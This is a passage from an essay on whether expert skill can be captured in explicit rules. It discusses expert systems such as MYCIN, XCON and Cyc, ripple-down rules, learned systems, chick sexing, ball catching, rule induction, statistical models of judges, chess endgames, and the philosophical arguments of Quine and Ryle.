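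MYCIN's rules were less independent than its builders had hoped. They wanted an expert to be able to add a rule without reading the rest, but an example in their chapter shows how this can fail. An expert enters another rule for *Bacteroides* with the same three conditions as the rule above, and also requires that the organism came from the blood and probably entered through the gut. The expert rates this conclusion at 9 out of 10. Any organism that meets the longer rule also meets the shorter one, so a program with both rules would combine 0.9 with 0.6 to get 0.96. If the expert meant 0.9 as the overall certainty, this result is too high. To write the rule correctly, the expert needs to know what other rules exist and how the engine combines their certainties. The builders later wrote software that flags such overlaps.

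This was a much bigger problem for XCON. *R1 Revisited* (Bachant and McDermott, 1984) describes its growth from fewer than a thousand rules to about 3,300 in four years. By 1987 it had 6,200, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen) reported that about half of them changed every year. The program still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change. When several rules fit a situation, the engine chose one based partly on how specific their conditions were, so adding a condition to one rule could stop another from running. Digital responded by rewriting XCON with a stricter structure that made the order of steps explicit.

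Much of this upkeep had nothing to do with tacit knowledge. Digital kept bringing out new products, so any description of its catalogue would have gone out of date. Interactions between rules become harder to manage as a system grows, and programmers have the same problem with ordinary software. Better organisation can reduce the problem, though the rewrite of XCON suggests that reorganising an existing rule base can take a lot of work.

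### What the rules left out

Expert systems often failed abruptly when a case fell outside the area they covered, a weakness known as brittleness. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observe in *Expert Systems* that narrow systems such as MYCIN often contain no statement of where their knowledge ends. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), the computer scientist John McCarthy gives the example of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, for whom MYCIN would recommend only two weeks of an antibiotic. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of dehydration by then.

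Any doctor could have supplied the missing rule, since the importance of fluids in cholera is standard textbook knowledge. It was missing because MYCIN's builders were working on other infections and had no reason to ask about it. No one can list in advance all the obvious facts a program might need.

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh tried to avoid narrowness by building INTERNIST-1 to cover all of internal medicine. They recorded its knowledge as scored links rather than if-then rules. For each of more than 500 diseases, they listed the associated findings and gave each finding two scores, one for how strongly it suggested the disease and one for how often patients with the disease had it. This took about 15 person-years. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tested the program on 19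 difficult published cases with a total of 43 confirmed diagnoses. The program found 25 of them, the doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in print found 35.

Miller and colleagues judged the program too unreliable for clinical use. Among other faults, it could not reason about where in the body a problem was or the order in which symptoms appeared, and it sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong disease. Doctors can explain anatomy and timing, but a list of findings with two numbers beside each could not record those explanations, so at least part of the failure came from the format.

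In some fields there may be little expertise to write down, so even rules that copied an expert perfectly would give disappointing results. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, points out that people cannot learn from experience if they rarely find out whether they were right. Life-insurance underwriters, for instance, may wait years for a claim to show whether they judged an applicant well. Bolger also cites a review of more than fifty comparisons in which clinical psychologists with years of practice were no more accurate in their judgements than graduate students.

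Douglas Lenat thought common sense would cure the brittleness of expert systems, and in 1984 he started a project called Cyc to supply it. His staff wrote down, in formal logic, everyday knowledge that encyclopedias leave out, such as the fact that dead people stay dead. They soon found that they could not keep everything consistent. For example, the statement that vampires do not exist conflicts with the statement that Dracula is a vampire. Cyc therefore divides its statements into contexts, called microtheories, and a statement only has to agree with others in the same context.

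Yuxi Liu's critical history, *Cyc* (2025), estimates that the project took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce about 30 million statements, and concludes that it failed. Lenat had expected that after some years of hand entry Cyc would know enough to learn mostly by reading, but it never did. Its builders point to practical uses. *Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers' Ad Hoc Queries* (Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues, 2010) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that helps medical researchers turn questions in English into database searches. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Gary Marcus, 2023) also argues that Cyc can give a traceable chain of reasoning for its answers, which language models cannot reliably do.

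Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus complained in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that outsiders had little published evidence to judge Cyc by, which makes its failure hard to interpret. People stated each of the millions of facts in Cyc, so it is hardly evidence that individual commonsense facts can't be put into words. But without good measurements, nobody can tell whether Cyc needed ten times as many statements or whether a large part of common sense does not consist of statements at all.

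### Storing each correction as an exception

In the 1980s Paul Compton helped maintain a program at the Garvan Institute in Sydney that commented on thyroid blood tests. About four years of corrections raised its accuracy from 96 to 99.7 per cent, but they also at least doubled the size of the rule base and cluttered individual rules with extra conditions. Compton and Jansen (1990), in *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition*, argue that engineers had misunderstood what experts were telling them. In their view, experts justify a conclusion rather than report how they reached it, and the justification depends on the context, including which other conclusions seem possible at the time. A specialist who says "her thyroid is underactive because this hormone is high" is explaining why the thyroid isn't healthy, not claiming that every patient with a high reading has an underactive thyroid.

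Their method, ripple-down rules, keeps each justification in the context where the expert gave it. When the program gets a case wrong, the expert supplies the right conclusion, and the program shows how this case differs from the one that prompted the faulty rule. The expert picks a difference that justifies the new conclusion. The program leaves existing rules unchanged and stores the difference and the new conclusion as an exception, which it checks only when the faulty rule applies.

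Here is a simplified example with two hormones. TSH tells the thyroid to work harder, and T4 is what the thyroid produces.

| Rule | When the program checks it | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | TSH is high | Underactive thyroid |
| 2 | Only if rule 1 applies | Patient takes thyroid tablets | Dose too low |
| 3 | Only if rule 2 applies | T4 is high | Tablets taken irregularly |

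Anna has high TSH and low T4 and takes no tablets. Her case prompts rule 1, which reports an underactive thyroid. Ben has the same results but takes thyroid tablets. The program gives him the same report, which is true but unhelpful because his doctor already knows. The expert wants it to report that Ben's dose is too low. Only the tablets distinguish him from Anna, so taking them becomes the condition of rule 2. Carla also takes tablets and has high TSH, but her T4 is high too. The expert suspects that she skipped her tablets for weeks and then took several just before the test. Her high T4 distinguishes her from Ben, so it becomes the condition of rule 3. Rules 2 and 3 are exceptions that apply only to people on tablets, so they don't change Anna's result.

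A drawback of this method is that the expert may have to repeat knowledge already in the rules. When Dev arrives with high TSH, high T4 and no tablets, only rule 1 applies to him, and it gives the wrong answer. Rule 3 already mentions high T4, but it belongs to a different context, so the expert has to add another exception for high T4.

The approach has worked on a large scale. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006) reports that one pathology laboratory added over 16,000 rules in 29 months, during which the program interpreted about 6 million cases, or about 375 for each new rule. The laboratory's specialists added the rules themselves as part of their normal work, without an engineer interviewing them. Much of the bottleneck in getting knowledge from experts therefore seems to have come from asking them for general rules, when they are much better at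 correcting particular mistakes.

Ripple-down rules do not try to represent how the expert thinks, which Compton and Jansen say experts do not report. They are also hard to read as a whole. Someone can follow the few rules behind a single conclusion, but 16,000 exceptions in the order they came up are not an account of pathology. The expert can also choose only among differences that the laboratory has recorded. If a doctor's judgement depends on how a patient looks and nobody has entered that, corrections cannot capture it.

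### Where learned systems took over

In other fields, engineers stopped writing rules because learning from data worked better. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a task into a program, which helps at first, but that general methods that can use more and more computing power then overtake it.

Speech recognition is one of his examples. In the 1970s, some research groups built programs around what people knew about words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Others used recordings to build statistical models of which sounds tend to follow which and how each tends to appear in the audio signal. The statistical models worked better, although for decades most of them still relied on hand-compiled pronunciation dictionaries. Tacit knowledge probably did matter here, because listeners tell "b" from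 "p" without effort, but few could say which cues they use, and those cues vary with the speaker and the neighbouring sounds.

Machine translation followed a similar course, and the availability of data was a major reason. Early commercial programs relied on dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. Around 1990, researchers at IBM began to estimate translations from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. These methods need millions of sentences that people have already translated, which earlier engineers did not have in digital form. Google replaced a rule-based system with a statistical one in the 2000s and moved to neural networks in 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster et al., 2016) found that the networks made an average of 60 per cent fewer errors than the statistical system on simple isolated sentences.

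The chess program Stockfish allows a cleaner comparison, because its developers replaced one part and left the rest largely in place. A chess program searches through possible moves and uses an evaluation function to score the positions it reaches. Stockfish's original evaluation function was written by hand and added up terms for things chess players talk about, such as the value of the pieces, the safety of the king and the structure of the pawns. The developers tuned the weights of these terms by playing huge numbers of test games. In 2020 they added a small neural network that had learned to score positions from examples. The new version won ten times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost. By 2024 the developers had removed the hand-written evaluation altogether.

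Before Stockfish had a neural network, explicit rules and a fast search already made it far stronger than any human chess player, even though the best players cannot fully explain how they judge a position. A learned evaluation worked better than the handwritten rules for judging positions. The search is still code that people wrote, including many rules of thumb about which moves to skip.

Sutton's argument is mainly about which methods win, and a method can lose because it is slower or more expensive to improve. But he also makes the stronger claim that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe them. The history he cites partly supports this, since it shows that people's descriptions were worse than what a machine could learn. It doesn't show whether someone could write out what the machine learned,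 and the engineers who switched to learning had little reason to try.

Hand-written rules remain the normal choice where the rules come first and the skill consists in applying them. With tax software, for example, a legislature has already put the knowledge into words, and the user needs the legally correct amount rather than a likely one. Keeping the rules up to date is still a burden. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2021) describes how the French tax authority calculates income tax with a program written in a special language from 1990, and how each year's changes in the law have made the program harder to maintain. Tax law also contains phrases that no programmer can reduce to arithmetic. In the United States, a business may deduct expenses that are "ordinary and necessary", and the software leaves the taxpayer to decide which expenses qualify.

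## Can rules be found by studying what experts do?

Knowledge engineers got most of their rules by asking experts for them. Researchers can also record what an expert could see and then did in many cases, and look for a rule that gives the same results. This could work where interviews fail, because the expert doesn't have to know the rule and may even deny it.

### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females before spending money on feed, but a rooster's comb takes about a month to appear. In the late 1920s the Japanese discovered a difference visible within hours of hatching, in a pinhead-sized bump inside the vent. A professional sexer squeezes the vent open, looks at the bump for about half a second, and sorts around 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 per cent accuracy. Sexers often say they have no idea how they decide. One said of a hard case, "There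 was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel" (Horsey, *The art of chicken sexing*).

The psychologist Irving Biederman had puzzled on and off for almost twenty years over a published set of 18 photographs of these bumps, half of them male, without finding any difference between the sexes. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes how he and Shiffrar found one with the help of Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They watched Carlson and asked him to circle the important part of each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the male bump bulges outwards and the female one is flat or hollow. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. The rule came partly from Carlson, who showed them where to look, and partly from the researchers, who examined what he had circled.

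The rule was on a single sheet. Readers had to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between or just above their ends. A round swelling, like a ball or a watermelon, indicates a male, and one that is flattish, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree, indicates a female.

Thirty-six students and staff at two universities then sorted the 18 photographs. Those at one university read the sheet, which took about a minute, and sorted the photographs again in a new order. Their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent. Those at the other university got no instructions, and their accuracy fell slightly, from 59 to 54 per cent. Five professionals with 18 to 36 years of full-time experience sorted the same photographs with 72 per cent accuracy.

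The pattern of errors is better evidence about the professionals' method than the scores are. Biederman and Shiffrar correlated how often novices and professionals got each photograph right. The correlation was 0.21 before the novices received the instructions and 0.82 afterwards. Novices who applied the rule had trouble with the same photographs as the professionals, which suggests that the professionals also rely on the shape of the bump. Some of the agreement may reflect poor photographs, though. In one picture, the camera angle makes a hollow bump appear to bulge, and all five professionals called the chick male.

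Reading instructions for a minute did not make novices better than professionals at the actual job. The photographs came from a study of rare and difficult types, and sexers normally press on a live bird to see how the bump changes shape. Weighting the scores by how common each type is would give the professionals 84 per cent and the instructed novices 90, both well below what professionals achieve in a hatchery. The sexers said they had needed about two and a half months on average to reach 95 per cent and between two and six years to reach their best. They spent most of those years learning rare types. One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand.

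These rare types affect a sexer's pay. In the 1960s one hatchery paid sexers one cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. At 95 per cent accuracy, a sexer who sorted 100 chicks would earn 95 cents and owe $1.75. He would break even at about 97 per cent and make 78 cents at 99.4 per cent, the average of the professionals' best results. So a short rule covers most chicks, but a sexer who knew only that rule would probably lose money.

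Biederman and Shiffrar think that chick sexers recognise each rare type by details that matter only for that type. They suggest that an illustrated album could teach these types much faster than waiting for examples to turn up. Such an album would be a long list of exceptions, rather like Compton's ripple-down rules. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would bring a beginner up to 99 per cent accuracy.

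Horsey argues that a sexer who "just sees" the answer is still using separate cues without noticing them. His evidence comes from experiments on reading. Skilled readers feel that they take in whole words at a glance, but when experimenters asked people whether a word named a flower, they often wrongly accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". They must have been turning the letters into sounds without being aware of it. This is an argument by analogy, but the chick study supports it, at least for the common types.

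### Catching a ball

Catching a ball requires continuous movement rather than a yes-or-no decision, and researchers have found a short rule for part of it. When a ball comes straight towards a fielder, he has to decide whether to run forwards or backwards. The rule uses his angle of gaze, which is how far above the horizontal he looks as he follows the ball.

The reason it works is simple geometry. Suppose that the ball leaves the thrower's hand at the catcher's eye level, and ignore air resistance. Let $u$ be the ball's forward speed, $T$ the total flight time and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. At time $t$ the ball is $\tfrac{1}{2}gt(T-t)$ above eye level, and its horizontal distance from the landing spot is $u(T-t)$. For someone standing on that spot, the tangent of the angle of gaze $\alpha$ is the height divided by the distance:

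$$\tan\alpha = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}gt(T-t)}{u(T-t)} = \frac{g}{2u}\,t$$

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate until the ball arrives, even while the ball is falling. The angle itself also keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Here are the angles for a ball that travels at 10 metres per second and lands after two seconds, 20 metres away:

| Time | Catcher 5 m too far back | Catcher on the landing spot | Catcher 5 m too far forward |
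|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10° | 14° | 20° |
| 1.0 s (ball at its highest) | 18° | 26° | 44° |
| 1.5 s | 20° | 36° | 90° (overhead) |
| 1.75 s | 16° | 41° | behind him |

A catcher will meet the ball if he runs so that his gaze keeps rising at a gently slowing rate. If his gaze starts to drop, he should run forwards, and if it rises faster and faster, he should run back. He does not need to work out where the ball will land. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, report that people in earlier experiments moved this way, and that the rule explained 99 per cent of the variance in the data. The gaze pattern also holds when there is air resistance.

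Reed and colleagues then asked people what they thought they were doing. Of 18 people who considered themselves good at ball games, only one, a physics student, mentioned the angle of gaze, and he got the answer wrong when he tried to derive it on the spot. Some others credited "experience". The rest said they watched for the highest point of the ball's flight. A catcher cannot see that point when the ball is coming straight at him, because his gaze does not change in any distinctive way when the ball reaches it.

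In a second experiment, Reed and colleagues explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change for different throws. The students were up to 98 per cent accurate about balls that fell short, went overhead or arrived high or low. For a ball caught at eye level, they scored 28 per cent but were just as confident. Most thought their gaze would go up and then down because the ball does. People who played at a high level did no better than those who hardly played.

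Nine more people were filmed catching balls while paying attention to their gaze, and immediately after each throw they picked a description of how it had moved from a list. For the catch closest to eye level, only one chose correctly. Six said their gaze had risen and then stayed constant, a fairly mild error because the angle changes slowly near the end. But two said it had dropped sharply at the last moment, when the film showed it had risen throughout. Anyone who ran so that their gaze rose and then fell would miss the ball.

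An interviewer who trusted these catchers would have written down a rule that doesn't work. The correct rule came from geometry and measurements of how people run. It covers only part of the skill, since it leaves out closing the hand on the ball. Researchers still disagree about what people do when they also have to run sideways, and a different quantity that rises and falls with the angle of gaze might guide the catcher instead.

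Reed and colleagues suppose that the brain carries out this rule through connections between nerve cells rather than storing it as a sentence. They describe a small artificial network that supports this idea. Peter McLeod and a colleague gave the network the changing angle of gaze as input and let it accelerate forwards or backwards. They kept the variants that got closest to the ball and recombined them for about 50 generations. The surviving networks followed the same rule as people, although nobody had programmed it in.

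### Diagnosing soybean diseases

Researchers studying ball catching could use physics to decide what to measure. Where no such theory exists, a program can search for rules in past cases, a method called rule induction. The program starts with a description of each case and its right answer, then looks for combinations of conditions that occur only in cases with the same answer.

The best-known comparison between induced rules and experts' own rules concerns soybean diseases. In a paper that first appeared in 1980, Michalski and Chilausky (1999) compared rules taken from plant pathologists with rules that a program derived from a few hundred diagnosed plants. Michalski, Davis and colleagues give the results on 340 test cases in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*. Both sets of rules could produce a shortlist when several diseases fitted about equally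 well.

| Result | Pathologists' rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease on the shortlist | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases offered | 2.9 | 2.64 |

People usually quote only the first row. The pathologists' rules nearly always included the right disease but ranked it first much less often. The scoring formula may partly explain this. It gave 80 per cent of the weight to the main symptoms and 20 per cent to the supporting ones for every disease, and Michalski and colleagues had assumed those figures.

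Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes an earlier round of the work. Rules from the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen got 83 per cent of 376 new cases right, and machine-induced rules got over 99 per cent. Jacobsen then revised his rules and reached 93 per cent, so he could state much of what he had left out once he saw the mistakes. He later adopted the machine's rules for his own reference.

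The result is hard to reproduce. Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham tried with a public copy of the test cases and failed. In *Soybean data explanation*, Bloedorn (1992) passed on her letters explaining the problem to the archive that distributed the data. Her copy listed 144 plants as having fallen over despite having normal stems, probably because someone had swapped the codes for yes and no. Michalski and Chilausky evidently used a different file, so her failure doesn't refute their result, but their figures still lack an independent check.

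Her letters also show how much induced rules depend on the cases used to produce them. For one leaf disease, the pathologists' rule required normal or high rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or low. The public file matched the induced rule, but a second file from Michalski's group matched the pathologists' rule. Someone who knows the disease might be able to tell which rule is right, but the program could use only the examples it was given.

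The induced rules are readable, but they don't necessarily match the pathologists' reasons. A plant can satisfy the induced rule for purple seed stain by having normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size. These conditions may separate the disease from the others in the collection, but they don't include purple coloring. A new disease that deformed the seeds could easily meet the same conditions. The program also depended on specialists to decide which symptoms to record and how finely to divide them. Michie thinks experts are good at making these choices even when they can't state whole rules.

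### Statistical models of a judge

The fitted weights that Slovic and Lichtenstein's review set against professionals' self-reports also make up a rule in their own right. For a case with measurements $x_1$ to $x_k$, such as a patient's test scores, the formula is

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted judgement. A statistician chooses the weights $b$ to bring the formula's answers as close as possible to the judge's past ones. The true outcomes play no part in this.

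A formula that copies an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists and trainees who had judged, from personality-test scores alone, whether each of 861 patients was neurotic or psychotic. He fitted a formula to each judge's ratings, and most of the formulas predicted the patients' actual diagnoses better than the judges did.

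The main reason is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who sees the same scores on Monday and Friday may rate them differently because he is tired or has just seen an unusual patient. The formula keeps his average policy and drops the variation. An equation from research on judgement makes this precise:

$$\text{judge's accuracy} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$$\text{model's accuracy} = G R_e$$

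Accuracy means correlation with the true outcome. $R_e$ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome, and $R_s$ measures how well the formula fitted to the judge predicts the judge's judgments. $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, so it is high when the judge picks up useful patterns that no weighted sum can express.

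Suppose that $G$, $R_e$ and $R_s$ are all 0.8. The model's accuracy is then 0.64. If $C$ is zero, the judge's accuracy is 0.51, a fifth lower than the model's, because he is inconsistent. He would need a $C$ of about 0.36 to match the model. A judge with valuable intuitions beyond the formula should beat his own model, so comparing the two is a way to measure one kind of tacit skill.

Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth (2008), in *Determinants of Linear Judgment*, combined results for 249 tasks from 86 articles and found that replacing judges with formulas fitted to their own judgements generally improved accuracy. However, these studies usually give the judge the same short list of facts as the formula, so they provide little evidence about the skill of noticing things, which MYCIN's evaluation also left out. The formulas typically correlate at about 0.8 with the judgements they imitate,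 so they are good evidence of what judges get right but don't fully describe what judges do.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes found a further reason for caution. He compared models of judges with formulas whose weights were random in size but had the correct sign, and with formulas that weighted every factor equally. The figures are correlations with the true outcome.

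| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (Illinois study) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, so the models' success can't come from a subtle balance of factors in the expert's head. It depends on knowing which facts matter and in which direction, and experts can often say that much.

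Goldberg had already produced a rule for the psychiatric task that a clerk could apply. The clerk adds three scores from the personality test, subtracts two others and classifies the patient as psychotic if the result is 45 or more. The rule was right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the average judge and 67 per cent for the best. Goldberg derived it from patients' diagnoses rather than psychologists' judgements, so it replaces the psychologists' skill without describing it.

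Cynthia Rudin makes a similar case about machine learning in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age and income, a simple model is often as accurate as an opaque one. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that can draw on more than 130 facts and that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Rudin and her colleagues had a program search data from a Florida county for the best short list of rules. The resulting list was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

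Both are wrong about a third of the time. Rudin's explanation is that when outcomes are hard to predict, many different models fit the data about equally well, and a set that large will often include a simple one. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one. The argument also doesn't extend readily to photographs or sound, where a single pixel or sample means nothing by itself. Even when a short rule matches an opaque model's accuracy, it doesn't explain how the opaque model works.

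### Chess endgames with known answers

Researchers can test a rule for a chess endgame with very few pieces on every possible position, whereas they can test rules about soybeans or patients only on the cases they happen to have. A computer starts from finished games, such as checkmates, marks the positions from which a player can force one of these in a single move, and works backwards until there are no more positions to mark. This produces a complete table of who wins from each position.

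Michie, who ran a machine-learning laboratory in Edinburgh, describes how the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan used such an endgame to test a rule-induction program called ID3. The program expresses its rules as a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an answer. It builds a tree that is right about a small set of examples and tests it on others. It then adds the failures to the set and builds a new tree from scratch. Quinlan wanted to know whether the side with a rook could be sure of winning a knight or giving checkmate by its second move. Chess masters can take half a minute to judge such a position and occasionally get it wrong.

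ID3 built a decision tree in 34 seconds from 715 example positions and 49 features that people had designed. The tree ran five times as fast as the best program Quinlan had written by hand, which had taken him months. But a chess master who looked at the tree could make no sense of it. The tree met the definition of an explicit rule because a computer could run it, but it was no help to a human reader.

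Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett, working in Michie's laboratory, tried to solve this problem with a method they called structured induction. An expert first divides the question into smaller questions that have names in chess, and divides those again if necessary. For each small question, the expert supplies example positions with the right answers, and the program induces a small tree from them. The tree's answer becomes a single yes-or-no feature in the tree one level up.

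Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, applied this to an endgame in which White has a pawn one step from promotion and Black has a rook. The task was to decide whether White, moving first, wins. With the pawn fixed in place, there are fewer than 240,000 ways to arrange the other three pieces. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, supplied examples, and the solution used nine small trees on four levels. For example, one tree tests whether Black threatens checkmate, and another tests whether Black's rook can attack two things at once.

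The finished rules classified every position correctly, and chess players could read them. For the same endgame, Shapiro also induced large single trees that were just as accurate, so the extra structure was needed only to make the rules understandable. Brian Gaines of the University of Calgary later reconstructed Shapiro's solution with a different program, which produces general rules with exceptions. His induced version was small and very similar to one that came from consulting experts.

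This is a rare case of a set of rules passing all four tests, if faithfulness means giving the right answers. Nobody claimed that the nine trees describe how Kopec thinks. Choosing the questions and features also took human effort, and the endgame is tiny compared with a full game of chess.

Michie concluded from this work that machine-made rules could describe a subject better than its experts could, and that such written knowledge might be worth more than the program that used it. His laboratory had found, he writes, that the more complex a mental skill is, the smaller the share of it experts can articulate, and that they reach the limit "surprisingly soon". He calls the tests conclusive but gives no figures. Shapiro adds a plausible reason for the limit: a chemical company hires a specialist to interpret spectra, not to explain how he does it.

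Michie's practical examples are modest but encouraging. A program for forecasting severe thunderstorms used 30 small rules induced from about 140 of nine million possible situations. It compared favourably with the official American forecasters in a number of test cases. Another program, for faults in large electrical transformers, agreed with its expert in all 30 tests. Jacobsen's decision to use the machine's soybean rules also supports Michie, but Quinlan's tree does not. Michie accepted that opaque rules could be dangerous in places like nuclear power stations.

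He and his wife later looked for endgames that no human understood. One was two bishops against a knight. Chess books had long held that the side with the knight could often draw, until Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed a table showing that the bishops nearly always win, though they may need as many as 66 moves. John Roycroft, a leading endgame scholar, studied this ending and then took a test on it. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports that he mastered only part of it.

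Roycroft had difficulty even though Thompson's table gives the right answer for every position, because the table doesn't group positions into ideas that a player could remember and use. His result doesn't prove that no such ideas exist, since he was one man with limited time and the table didn't help him find them. Michie and Hayes-Michie hoped that programs could invent the intermediate concepts that Kopec had supplied for Shapiro, and they reported early progress.

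They also tried an even harder ending, two bishops against a queen, with about a hundred million positions. The table itself was hard to check, because the only method they knew was to build a second one from scratch and compare the two. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into meaningful phases. Only three replied, and all asked the researchers not to publish their comments.

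## Do philosophical arguments show that some skill cannot be put into rules?

Researchers worked out the rule for catching a ball without relying on what catchers say. Some philosophers think that even this kind of outside study could not produce rules for some other skills. If they are right, the second step of the inference, that nobody can write down what skilled people cannot say, is true of at least some skills, and further research would not change that. Their arguments are mostly about people, and their conclusions differ considerably. A distinction that the American philosopher W. V. Quine drew in a dispute about grammar helps clarify the scope of each argument.

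### Following a rule and fitting one

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two textbooks of English grammar, one in the old Latin style and one modern, whose different rules allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first book and boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit what every boy says. But for Quine, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it, so each grammar guides only the boys who learned from it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native speakers without guiding them, just as a stone's fall fits the law of falling bodies.

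Noam Chomsky and his followers believed in something between the two. In their view, native speakers have one particular grammar in their minds, which shapes what they say even though they can't state it, and linguists should try to find out which grammar it is. Quine asked what could count as evidence for one grammar over another. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while another divides it into A and BC. If both allow the same sentences, listening to what people say will never show which grammar they have. Asking them doesn't help either, since the linguist doesn't yet know what would make one answer right. Quine allowed that other behaviour might help, such as which ways of transforming a sentence speakers accept. Chomsky replied, roughly, that every science has to choose between theories that fit the same data, and that new kinds of evidence can turn up. King writes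 in *Quine and Chomsky* that most people think Chomsky answered Quine's objection, but King disagrees.

A rule can relate to a skill in three ways. People may consult it, as a clerk consults the instructions on a tax form. It may correctly describe the process that produces their behaviour, whether or not they know it, which is what Reed and colleagues believe about catchers and the angle of gaze. Or it may only give the same results, as a stored list of answers can match the output of a program that counts votes. Writing a skill down requires rules that give the same results as the skill, and faithful rules must also describe the process. The skilled person need not consult them. An argument that experts do not consult rules can therefore be sound and still leave open whether anyone could write their skill down.

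### Ryle's regress

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle (1946) argued against the theory that an action is intelligent only if the person first thinks of a suitable principle and then applies it. He objected that people can also think of principles well or badly. A chess player may recall the wrong maxim, or recall the right one and not see how to use it. If doing anything well requires first thinking of a principle, then thinking of that principle well requires first thinking of another, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin.

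He also imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical hint he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and still plays stupidly, because he can't tell which hint suits the position. A further hint about when to use the others wouldn't help, because he could misapply that too. Lewis Carroll had made a similar point about logic. A pupil who accepts the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows isn't helped by an extra premise that if these premises are true, the conclusion is true.

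Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, restates the regress with an instruction manual. Someone who follows the manual has to know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If he needed instructions for applying the manual, he would need further instructions for applying those, and so on. People must therefore be able to use at least some skills without instructions. This modest conclusion seems right, but it leaves open which skills these are and whether an observer could describe them.

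The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains that philosophers still disagree about how to state Ryle's argument precisely. They also disagree about whether it works. In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson objected that people constantly use their knowledge of facts without thinking about it first. Someone who leaves a room uses his knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, without reciting it to himself. If knowledge of facts can work like that, the regress never starts. Stanley and Williamson also argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, a person who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for him to ride, and he knows this in a practical manner connected with doing it.

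This account has many critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* defends Ryle against the idea that a situation simply triggers the right piece of knowledge. Philosophers introduced that knowledge to explain why the action was intelligent, and it can't explain this if using it takes no intelligence. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, finds no reason to take Stanley and Williamson's proposal seriously, and Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, calls it highly contested.

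Whether skill consists of knowing facts, as Stanley and Williamson argue and Ryle denies, makes little difference to whether it can be written down. If Stanley and Williamson are right, a cyclist knows something like "this is a way to ride", where "this" refers to what he is doing, but nobody could learn to ride from that sentence. If Ryle is right, the cyclist's skill does not consist of facts he knows, but a physicist may still be able to describe how he keeps his balance.

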